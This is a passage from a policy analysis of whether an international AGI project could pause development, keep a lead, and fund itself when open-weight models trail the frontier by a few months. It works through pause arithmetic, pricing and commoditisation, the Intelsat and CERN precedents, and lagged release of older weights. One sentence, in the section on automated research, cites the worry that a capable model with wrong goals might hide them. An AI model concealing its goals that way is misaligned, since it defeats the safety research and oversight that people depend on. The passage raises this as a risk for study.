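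A single pause of 7 months would be enough to investigate one bad result and, if training took about three months, perhaps to train a replacement model, but probably not to solve the underlying problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a few months are probably too little (interview in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did all the research themselves. Kokotajlo is more worried than most, but 7 months would look comfortable only if the project were far more optimistic than he is.

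Repeated short pauses are easier to sustain. One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is for the United States to stop frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and convene other countries to draft treaties. If outsiders keep up a constant pace, each month-long pause shrinks the project's lead by 1.17 points, so an 8-point lead allows six pauses and leaves about one point. The project could keep pausing for one month in every three indefinitely if it advanced at one and a half times the outsiders' pace in the other two.

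If outsiders borrow from the project, it wouldn't need to speed up between pauses. After each pause they have less left to copy, so they fall behind again when the frontier moves. In the illustration with *a* at 0.5, if the project stood still for one month in three and otherwise moved at its usual pace, its average lead would settle at about 3.3 points. It would keep some lead on average if it paused less than about 57% of the time. This is the most favourable result for MacAskill's plan, although his project would have to accept a much smaller lead, and outsiders' releases would sometimes use it up at once.

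Slowing down slightly would use up even less of the project's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would add up to a disadvantage of perhaps 1 to 2% in the race. If 2% meant that the project advanced 2% more slowly than the outsiders, it would lose 0.28 points a year and take nearly 29 years to lose an 8-point lead. Most safety work therefore does not threaten the lead. Open releases put pressure on a project that stops or slows sharply, but they are a poor reason to skip tests.

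No lead can support a permanent halt. Whenever *a* is above zero, outsiders eventually arrive, and the project alone can at most choose roughly when. A permanent halt would need outsiders to stop too, and MacAskill's draft treaty would not require that. Countries would keep their benefits under the treaty as long as they trained no model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one 170th of that. The project could lower the threshold later, but the treaty as drafted would let developers of today's open models continue.

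### How automated research changes the arithmetic

AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that they will do all of it by the end of 2028. If automation made outsiders' research and borrowing *m* times faster, every pause budget would shrink to 1/*m* of its length.

| What outsiders do during the pause | Pause budget now | At three times the speed | At ten times the speed |
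|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up the frontier's recent pace | 7 months | 2.3 months | 3 weeks |
| Borrow less as the gap closes | 10 months | 3.4 months | 1 month |
| Lose all access and rely on their own work | 16 months | 5.3 months | 7 weeks |

Open models could themselves speed up progress outside the project. Once they can do useful AI research, every outside laboratory can use them for it. But the experiments require chips, which outsiders are short of, so automation would probably speed up their work less than the project's.

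The project would also be the first to automate its research, and *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a member of the evaluation group METR, warns that on a steep enough curve a small lead can quickly become an overwhelming one. The lead would grow in points, but it may not grow at all in months. Suppose the project is 8 points ahead when it automates its research. It then runs at triple speed for three months, gains 10.5 points and stops. Outsiders gain 3.5 points in those three months, so the lead is now 15 points, or about 13 months at the outsiders' normal speed. But outsiders need less than four more months to reach the level at which they can automate their own research. If they then also move at triple speed, they cover the remaining 10.5 points in three months. The project can therefore pause for just under 7 months before outsiders catch up, the same as if it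 had stopped as soon as it automated its research.

A sprint lengthens the pause only if outsiders can't repeat the progress as fast. The ratio of the project's computing power to its followers' therefore matters more than the project's lead when it stops. This is also the best argument for MacAskill's plan to concentrate resources, since followers with a small fraction of the project's chips would take much longer to repeat its progress.

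Automation would speed up safety work too. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the pause comes late, when AI systems are already very useful for safety work, and ends when people hand that work over to them. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, a 2-month pause could fit as much of it as a 7-month pause would today. Carlsmith also expects automated research to help a great deal. But negotiations, inspections and parliamentary votes would still take as long as they do now, and a convention of governments is unlikely to finish a treaty in three weeks. Kokotajlo raises a more basic problem. A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them, and the safety research would then depend on systems that people had reason to doubt.

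### Why catching up need not force an advance

When outsiders publish a model's weights, the project gets them too. If an open model overtook the project's own, the project's engineers could download it, check it for hidden faults, run it on far more chips than most other users have, and build their next model on it. An open release could therefore erase the project's whole lead but couldn't keep the project behind. A closed rival that overtook the project would be a much bigger threat, because the project couldn't get its weights. Open developers sometimes hold models back too, as Z.ai did for a while with GLM-5.3, so the project couldn't always catch up this way.

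A project that stopped because it couldn't trust its newest model would also gain little by resuming, since its reason for stopping would still apply. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries racing to build superintelligence. If your country gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival is certain to rush, you do slightly better by rushing too. If the rival doesn't rush, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. Going slowly can be the best choice for both countries as long as each expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

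The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two assumptions behind the case for forced advance: that outsiders would press on whatever the project did, and that the project's next model would be safer than theirs. The first is doubtful if outsiders borrow heavily from the project's work. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China as well. However, Carlsmith concedes that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway. Open releases make that problem harder, because one such developer is enough to give everyone access to more capable models.

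The project could still do useful work if it dropped out of the race. Carlsmith points out that developers who drop out can continue to provide safety research as a public good, and can put more of their resources into it than before. Strong open models would help, since researchers can examine their weights directly. But some faults may appear only in models more capable than any the project has, and the developers of those models may ignore its advice.

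The project could do useful defensive work even if its model were no better than the attackers'. To protect a hospital network, it has to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. With an equal model, it could run many more copies, and software companies could show it source code that attackers can't see. A better model would find flaws that an equal one misses, and even a few weeks' head start would let the project repair some of them before attackers had the same tools.

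Governments and hospitals may also want a model that runs on secure premises, with a supplier who keeps records and takes responsibility for failures. Developers of open models rarely offer this. The project could provide this service with its own model or a downloaded open one. The service would have public value even if customers did not pay enough to cover its costs.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a project prepare for this possibility from the start. She writes about an American government project, but most of her advice applies equally to an international one. Technical staff and leaders could both call an emergency halt. A board with legal authority would approve each new stage, and a separate division would track adversaries' progress and plan how to respond if they pulled ahead. She also wants leaders to keep open the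 option of giving up rapid development and relying on diplomacy instead. Without that option, a project would probably treat every strong open release as a reason to speed up.

Kokotajlo's own team goes further and wants other developers to catch up. Its Plan A is a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and can each verify what the other is doing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would let companies in several countries reach comparable capability, because the team fears one project with an overwhelming lead. This is safe only if everyone stops at roughly the same ceiling. The plan therefore requires laboratories to publish their research, and if the deal broke down, computing power built after it was made would be destroyed. Otherwise, Kokotajlo warns, a resumed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as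 much computing power. A joint project would have no such shared ceiling with outsiders who had not agreed to one.

On balance, open releases would limit how long a joint project could pause and stay ahead, but they would not force it to advance once it had lost its lead. Its members might well insist on advancing anyway, particularly if they had funded the project in order to lead.

### Which aims need a lead

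| Aim of the joint project | Effect of outsiders catching up |
|---|---|
| Breathing space while AI research speeds up | The project loses it, because it can no longer hold the pace down by stopping |
| Keeping a dangerous capability in few hands | The project loses it when the floor reaches that capability, and a stronger model of its own doesn't restore it |
| Preventing anyone from building AI that people can't control | A lead gives warning and time to negotiate, but only stopping outsiders would achieve the aim |
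| Independence from foreign suppliers | Little harm, and members can use the open models themselves |
| Safety research and defence | Less warning of new dangers, but most of the work continues |
| Influence over other governments | Some loss, depending on what the project offers them |

It is harder to say whether a joint project would need to stay ahead to influence other countries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape its norms and rules. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it benefits if governments agree. The argument is also too general for a joint project, which would influence other countries through specific offers. Free models would weaken some of the offers MacAskill proposes, such as cheap access and a share of the profits, but members could still grant or refuse trade without being ahead. The promise he proposes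 to respect other countries' sovereignty is valuable only if the project could otherwise overpower them, which would require a large lead.

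## Could a joint project earn its keep when nearly equal models are free?

A joint project would have to pay for chips and staff even if it could do its work without a lead over outside models. MacAskill proposes that his project earn this money by selling access to its models, and that it share the profits with the countries that invest in it. Whether this would work depends on how much customers will pay for its models when they can use a nearly equal one for little more than the cost of the chips to run it.

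### How an open release sets the price

Open releases quickly lead to commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and their price falls towards the cost of supply. Every company that hosts an open model sells the same thing, so one that charges well above its costs loses customers to the others. The hosts didn't pay for the training, so the price settles near the cost of chips and electricity. This doesn't require a subsidy, although a state that paid for training could keep new free models coming.

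A closed developer can charge extra only for what its model adds. Suppose hosts charge *c* to do a task with an open model, and the result is worth *w* to the customer. The closed model's result is worth *v*. The customer gains *w* − *c* from the open model, so the most it will pay for the closed one is

*p* = *c* + (*v* − *w*)

If an open model does $9 worth of work for $1, and a closed model does $10 worth, the closed developer can charge at most $2. When a better open model does $10 worth of work for the same $1, the limit falls to $1. If the closed model also costs $1 to run, its developer has nothing left for training.

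The value *v* covers everything the customer gets, including technical support, security and confidence that the model will finish the job. Reliability matters most on long tasks, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. A small advantage can therefore justify a much higher price, but only on some kinds of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models can also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open models reach about four months later.

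### How much a model must earn before an open one matches it

Suppose the project spends $10 billion on a model and can charge a premium only until an open model matches it. If that takes four months, the project must earn $2.5 billion a month above the cost of running the model to recover its spending. If it takes eight months, the project must earn $1.25 billion a month. Those margins equal 44% and 22% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $5.7 billion.

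Ten billion dollars is more than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run of 2028, though they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. Tripling the $6.6 billion, the smallest increase MacAskill has in mind, gives about $20 billion. Recovering that in four months would take $5 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire revenue. The larger runs are meant to lengthen the lag, but if a run costs three times as much and the lag doesn't also triple, the project will need a higher margin each month than before.

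The example is too favorable to the project in some ways. It assumes that the premium stays the same until the last day, but customers would pay less as open models caught up. If the premium fell in a straight line, the project would have to start with twice the monthly margin, or $5 billion with a four-month lag and $2.5 billion with an eight-month lag. New customers take time to sign up, and other closed developers would compete for them. The project would also have to pay for experiments and failed training runs.

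In other ways the example is too harsh. Changing supplier takes work, so customers don't all leave as soon as an open model catches up. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months and argues that the difficulty of switching keeps customers for longer. It puts the share of the business coding market held by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54%, and notes that customers have built the tool into the way they test and release software. If the project's premium halved every six months and never quite disappeared, a starting margin of about $1.2 billion a month would eventually recover the $10 billion. The project could also reuse much of its data and many of its methods in the next model.

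### Prices at equal capability

The most careful price comparison comes from AISI's hacking tests. For each pair of closed and open models, AISI priced the tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, which did about as well on the short exercises, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while its nearest open equivalent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost 28 cents. On the long simulated attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through hosts other than the developers, so the real costs may have differed.

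General indexes also show a gap. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% less per task, even though OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%. In September, Mozilla compared list prices with scores on the same index. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the scores come from Artificial Analysis, and anyone can check the prices.

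*China's cheap AI flood*, a note from the consultancy Sinolytics, reports a much larger price gap. DeepSeek charges $0.28 for a million output tokens from V4 Flash, while Anthropic charges $25 for the same number from Claude Opus 4.8. These models are far from equal, so most of that gap is not due to commoditisation.

| Source | Open model | Closed model | Closed price as a multiple of the open price |
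|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, per solved task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 |
| AISI, per solved task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 |
| Fortune, per task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna, one point ahead | 2.5 |
| Mozilla, list price | Best open model | Closed leader, three points ahead | 1.7 |
| Mozilla, list price | Best open model | Claude Fable 5, two points ahead | 3.3 |
| Sinolytics, list price | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8, much stronger | 89 |

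Apart from V4 Pro, the closed models cost roughly two to three times as much as open models of similar ability. List prices don't show how many customers still pay them, since a developer can leave an old model at its old price after most of its customers have moved to a newer one. The closed developers' price cuts are better evidence of pressure. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Anthropic has lost a modest amount of revenue to price cuts so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's share prospectus that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. At the old prices and with the same usage, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher.

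### How much work open models do

Open models now process a large share of the tokens on platforms that publish figures. Vercel runs a gateway that gives web developers access to many different models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, and that the average price per token fell by 23.2%. On OpenRouter, leading Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That figure counts Chinese models rather than open ones, and a few Chinese models are closed.

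OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that one host of open models, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, more than OpenRouter's total daily traffic in November. Fireworks' volume was also twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers was handling at the end of March.

Open models' share of tokens overstates their share of income, because their tokens are cheaper. If open models process 56% of tokens at 40% of the closed price, they receive about 34% of the spending, and at a tenth of the closed price they receive 11%. Gateway data also leave out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some reports list Airbnb among the companies adopting Chinese models, but Airbnb told CNBC that its use of them was "limited" and went only through certified American providers, according to Sinolytics.

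In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". He was still asking in November whether the market for running open models was negligible compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage figures show that many developers find open models good enough, but they can't show how much income the closed developers have lost.

### What closed developers earn

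OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast with open models only months behind them. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter (a rate of $68 billion a year), up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of the previous year. OpenAI was at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while the lag stayed at about six months, so a lag of that length can hardly be short enough to remove a closed developer's premium.

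Growth has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and insiders blame the halt on customers who have not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Annualised revenue is a loose measure because companies calculate it by scaling up income from a recent period to a full year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it does this.

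Open models probably explain only part of the slowdown. Forlini says OpenAI slowed mainly because its new model was poorly received. She also mentions competition from Google and from Amazon's Ergo, though Ergo came out too late to affect November's figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong release from OpenAI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both companies seem to have lost ground to closed rivals at least as much as to open models.

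Customers appear to be looking for cheaper options. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. These are anecdotes from June, and Anthropic's revenue has risen a lot since.

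A developer earns its keep when its revenue covers its costs, and Anthropic is much closer to that than OpenAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the first version of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter and expects to burn $45 billion this year.

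Anthropic has thus come close to covering its costs with open models half a year behind. A joint project could hope to do the same, but it would need a product as successful as Claude and would have to keep growing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### Natural monopoly or commodity?

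Abecassis and colleagues expect the leaders' advantages to last because they think AI tends towards natural monopoly, where one large supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training costs the same however many customers there are, and serving one more customer costs little, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. It can also spend its profits on developing a next model that its followers can't afford. They cite OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as signs that investors expect durable advantages.

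Open releases undermine the first part of this argument. Suppose a closed developer spends $10 billion on training and sells 10 billion tasks that each cost $1 to run. It must charge $2 a task to break even. A company that hosts an equally good open model can break even at $1, because somebody else has paid for the training. Selling more tasks brings the closed developer's break-even price closer to $1, but never all the way down. A natural monopoly is therefore safe only if its rivals also have to charge for their fixed costs. The investments that Abecassis and colleagues cite show what investors believed, and investors can be wrong about future prices.

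The second part has held up better. Anthropic's growth gives it more money for chips than any open developer is known to have, and its lead might widen if AI systems took over more of the research. But if size alone protected the company, it would not have to keep renewing its lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and an admission that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

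The two arguments seem to apply to different parts of the market. Capability that is half a year old is becoming a commodity, but customers still pay well for the newest models. This is encouraging for a project that keeps advancing, but one that wants to stop would lose its income as the open models caught up.

### Investors and the example of Intelsat

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for a joint project, shows how investors can benefit from such a project while it has no serious competitors. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members contributed capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technology, and contracts where their companies could compete on price and quality.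 Comsat, the American company that managed the system, raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, and investors wanted to buy more shares than it offered.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, with much help from governments. Its founding agreements did not allow separate regional systems. In 1965 the United States forbade launches of other communications satellites from its territory, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own that could carry commercial communications satellites until 1979. The US government also pressed the telephone company AT&T to favour satellites over new undersea cables.

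Intelsat's competition grew gradually. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, a European regional system began operating in 1982, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988, and in the 1990s such cables took over Intelsat's ordinary telephone business. Rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Because its rules forbade charging different customers different prices, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Its richer members no longer saw a reason to support it, and it became fully private in 2001.

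An AI project would have far less time than Intelsat, which launched its first satellite seven years before the first domestic rival appeared. Open models currently follow closed ones in about half a year. Intelsat's rivals also had to pay for their own satellites and charge their customers enough to cover them. Investors in an AI project could count on a return only if its members controlled advanced chips as firmly as the United States once controlled launchers. The project would also benefit if it could charge more for demanding work than for ordinary office tasks, because a free model that was good at office tasks would then not bring down every price.

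Forethought raises the possibility that AGI could set off explosive economic growth and bring unprecedented returns on capital. A project that had AGI a few months before anyone else might then repay its investors in that time. But in that case, investors would stand to lose most from a pause at the stage when MacAskill wants to be able to pause. If a project earning a premium of $2.5 billion a month paused for a year and outsiders caught up after seven months, it would lose $12.5 billion over the remaining five, even if the premium held up for the first seven. A project without investors could accept that loss much more easily.

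### Contributions and guaranteed purchases

CERN's member states fund it through annual contributions roughly in proportion to their national income. It doesn't sell its discoveries, so competitors can't take away its revenue. Abecassis and colleagues suggest adapting this funding arrangement for AI. Members could give money, computing power, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights according to what they gave. They argue that the investment would leave members with skilled people, data and infrastructure even if the project never reached the frontier.

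Open releases would not reduce these contributions directly, and the money would keep arriving during a pause. The danger is political, because members would have to explain at every budget why they were paying for the project when nearly equal models were free. CERN's members don't face this question, since nobody offers them a free particle accelerator. Tying access to contributions would make the spending harder to justify, because each member could see the value of its access falling as open models improved. Members could protect the project better by fixing their contributions for several years and justifying them by the safety research and independence that the money buys.

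Governments have not yet shown that they would pay enough for a joint project. EFAI's starting budget is a small fraction of what CFG estimated a "CERN for AI" would need.

A third way to fund a project is for members to promise in advance to buy its services. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the project guarantee its members cheap access, whereas a purchase guarantee would oblige the members to buy. This would give the project a steady income and let it borrow against future payments. But as open models caught up, more of each payment would become a subsidy. If members paid 2.5 times the price of an equivalent open model, $6 billion of a $10 billion contract would be subsidy. At the 45-fold gap that AISI found for V4 Pro, nearly all of the contract would be subsidy.

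Members might still consider some of that money well spent. Abecassis and colleagues argue that armed forces and critical infrastructure should not depend on systems whose owners can restrict their use, and a member government might pay a lot for a supplier it partly controls. The case is weaker for ordinary offices, because a certified host can provide some of the same assurance with an open model, as Airbnb's arrangement shows. Guarantees limited to defence and critical infrastructure would therefore be easier to justify, but they would bring in less money.

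State contributions would be the most reliable source of funding if open models stayed close behind, and they would suit a project that wanted to be able to pause. The members could pay for training out of their budgets and charge users only for the cost of running the models. The project could then match the prices of companies that host open models, and it could afford to publish its own older models if it saw a reason to. It would lose very little income if it paused. But the members would have to accept from the start that they would probably never get the training money back.

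## Could the project publish its own older models to drive out outside developers?

A joint project that didn't depend on sales could compete with outside developers by publishing the weights of each of its models for free after a fixed delay, a policy known here as lagged release. If the delay were short enough, the project's old model would be better than anything outsiders could publish. Users would have little reason to choose the outsiders' models and investors little reason to fund them, so the project would largely decide how fast the best openly available models improved.

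Nobody seems to have developed this strategy in detail. The nearest academic proposal, *Position* (2025), would require frontier developers to publish small "analog" models some time after their large ones. These models are meant to help safety researchers and would be a small fraction of the original's size, so they would hardly displace a strong open model. The blogger johndennison suggests in *DeepSeek's Advice to OpenAI* that OpenAI open-source its older models and sell the infrastructure around them, but the aim is to rescue OpenAI's income. Elon Musk's xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was about a year old, which was far too late to displace anyone.

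### How soon the project would have to publish

If outside developers are four months behind, the project must publish its models sooner than that to drive them out, say when the models are three months old. The floor then rises by one month of progress, or about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index, and the project's pause budget falls from about seven months to six.

Three months would still be too long, because a published model gets older until the next one replaces it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 2.3 months apart. If the project kept the same rhythm and published each model at three months, its best published model would be 5.3 months old just before the next one came out. Outsiders who were steadily four months behind would have the best open model for more than half of the time. To stay ahead throughout, the project needs

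*d* + *T* < *L*

where *d* is the delay before publication, *T* is the time between its models and *L* is the outsiders' lag. With *L* at four months and *T* at 2.3, the delay must be under 1.7 months. If the lag is really six months, the project can wait 3.7.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index after 64 days. To publish an equally capable open-weight model first, Anthropic would have had to release Fable 5.1's weights within those 64 days, before its successor was on sale.

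In return, the project might be able to pause for longer. If lagged release had driven every near-frontier outsider out of business, the floor would stop rising when the project stopped publishing. Former rivals would need some time, *R*, to rebuild their teams and train a new model. The project gives up *L* − *d* months of its lead for a chance *p* of gaining *R* months, so the strategy lengthens its expected pause only if

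*pR* > *L* − *d*

For the table, suppose *R* is three months, roughly the time it takes to train a large model. Suppose also, as before, that a model costs $10 billion and loses its price premium once equally good weights are free.

| Policy, with outsiders four months behind | Lead given up | Monthly margin needed to recover $10 billion | Chance of removing all strong outsiders needed to break even |
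|---|---|---|---|
| No lagged release | None | $2.5 billion | – |
| Publish at 3 months | 1 month | $3.3 billion | 1 in 3 |
| Publish at 1.7 months | Up to 2.3 months | $5.9 billion | 3 in 4 |

The chance has to cover all strong outsiders, because any one that kept training would keep raising the floor. The project would also have to suspend its publication schedule during a pause, or it would publish its newest model within a few weeks or months and lose its lead. The margin in the last row is slightly more than Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so only a project with public funding could afford to publish that early. A project with no lead to protect, such as EFAI if it decides to publish its models, would lose much less by publishing early.

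### What outsiders could do with the weights

Published weights would also help the outside developers. They could start from the project's model, skipping the first and most expensive stage of training, and collect its full reasoning without fake accounts or limits on use. If they could quickly add a month's worth of improvement to a three-month-old model, their models would be only two months behind the frontier, and the project would have to publish even sooner to stay ahead.

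Developers already build on each other's weights in this way. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a report by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. The report is summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("In the past seven months, American open-source models copied China's homework"). Many of the adaptations only compress a model or fit it to a particular chip, so the count is better evidence of how common reuse is than of how much capability it adds. Before DeepSeek-R1, Chinese developers relied on American-trained models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

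The project could attach a licence that forbids anyone to use its weights to train a competing model. Developers of open models already attach other conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that many such terms are untested in court. A licence from the joint project would be even harder to enforce against a developer in a country outside it.

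### When a free model keeps rivals out

Economists call a related strategy limit pricing. A company that is already in a market sets its price so low that a newcomer could not recover the cost of entering. Suppose training a model costs *F*, the newcomer expects to sell *q* tasks at a price *p* each, and each task costs *c* to run. (Here *p* is a price, whereas above it was a chance.) If it also gets a benefit *B* from somewhere other than sales, it will enter if

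(*p* − *c*)*q* + *B* > *F*

An equally good free model pushes *p* down to *c*, so the first term disappears and the newcomer enters only if *B* is greater than *F*. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at $200 million, which a start-up that depends on sales could not recover. Chinese provincial vouchers covering 20 to 50% of the computing bill would still leave it $100–160 million short. A state that wanted its own supply of AI, or a company like Alibaba, could pay the whole amount.

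The weakness of ordinary limit pricing is that rivals may expect the price to go back up once they are gone. The project can't take back published weights, so its low price for that model is permanent. But it can stop publishing new models, and investors who expected it to stop would have a reason to keep funding an outside developer.

Lagged release might deter cloud companies more than their wealth suggests. If Alibaba could rent out computers to run the project's model, training its own would bring in only the extra business that a home-grown model attracts. Free models from the project would also make it harder for outsiders to win publicity and recruits, since fewer people notice the second-best open model. Lagged release is less likely to deter a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers, because it would still depend on the project for future versions.

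*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. It analyses a developer that sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information to publish, knowing that a rival will appear later. The developer's customer is a company that adapts the AI model for end users. The more the customer uses the model, the better it gets at working with it and the less likely it is to leave. But published information and tools also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The developer therefore chooses full openness only when it expects to lose the customer anyway and wants to earn as much as possible first. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer seeks profit, so their results do not carry over directly to a project willing to charge nothing. Still, the results suggest that a low price and familiarity keep customers loyal, while publication can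 help a rival.

The project could therefore get much of the deterrent effect of publishing its older models by selling access to them at cost. The price would fall about as far, and the project could still filter requests and withdraw a model. Outside developers would keep the customers who insist on running models on their own computers, and could still distil the project's models, though less easily than if they had the weights.

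### What American releases did to Chinese ones

American companies have given away strong models several times, for commercial reasons. If free models drive out rivals, Chinese open models should have lost users or funding afterwards. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most careful count of users, based on downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models.

| American release | Standing among open models at release | Use it won | Chinese models afterwards |
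|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | First | Meta's models were the basis of 44% of new adaptations in August 2024 | Took the lead in capability in December 2024 and in total downloads in July 2025 |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Behind the best Qwen model | 37.8 million downloads of the larger version by May 2026 | Lead in total downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026 |
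| Nemotron (Nvidia), several versions | Behind the best Chinese models | 30.7 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026 | Qwen alone had 942 million downloads in all by March 2026 |
| Ergo (Amazon), December 2026 | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index | Too early to know | Too early to know |

Llama 3.1 came closest to what the strategy requires. Meta did not need income from the model and gave it away when it was the best open model and only 71 days behind the frontier. DeepSeek published V3 five months later and R1 the month after that. By February 2026 Llama's share of new adaptations had fallen to 11%, while Qwen's had reached 69%. One release therefore failed to keep rivals out, but nobody has tried releasing a new leading model every two or three months, as the joint project would have to.

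The gpt-oss models show that users will readily download an American model when it suits them. The larger version had six times as many downloads as the next most popular model of similar size, and the smaller one also led its class. Yet total downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million to 1.15 billion in the year to March 2026, while those of American models grew from 177 million to 723 million. The market was expanding so fast that gpt-oss could succeed without taking users from other developers. Chinese models might have grown even faster without gpt-oss, but we can't tell from these totals.

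Other counts also put China ahead, though they cover different models and periods. For 2025, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in August in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports over 3 billion downloads in six months for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Zhang attributes these figures to Hugging Face, and they can't be added to Lambert and Brand's.

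Downloads are a poor measure of what the project would care about. Automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Among all models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The project could therefore lead the download charts with small models without changing the floor. OpenRouter's figures for paid use are more relevant, and they show the same trend. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models' share of the tokens that leading open models process there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to nothing in the first eight months of 2025.

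American releases don't seem to have cut off Chinese developers' funding either. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, five months after gpt-oss came out, and DeepSeek has since taken on outside investors. Nobody has measured whether they would have raised more without the American competition.

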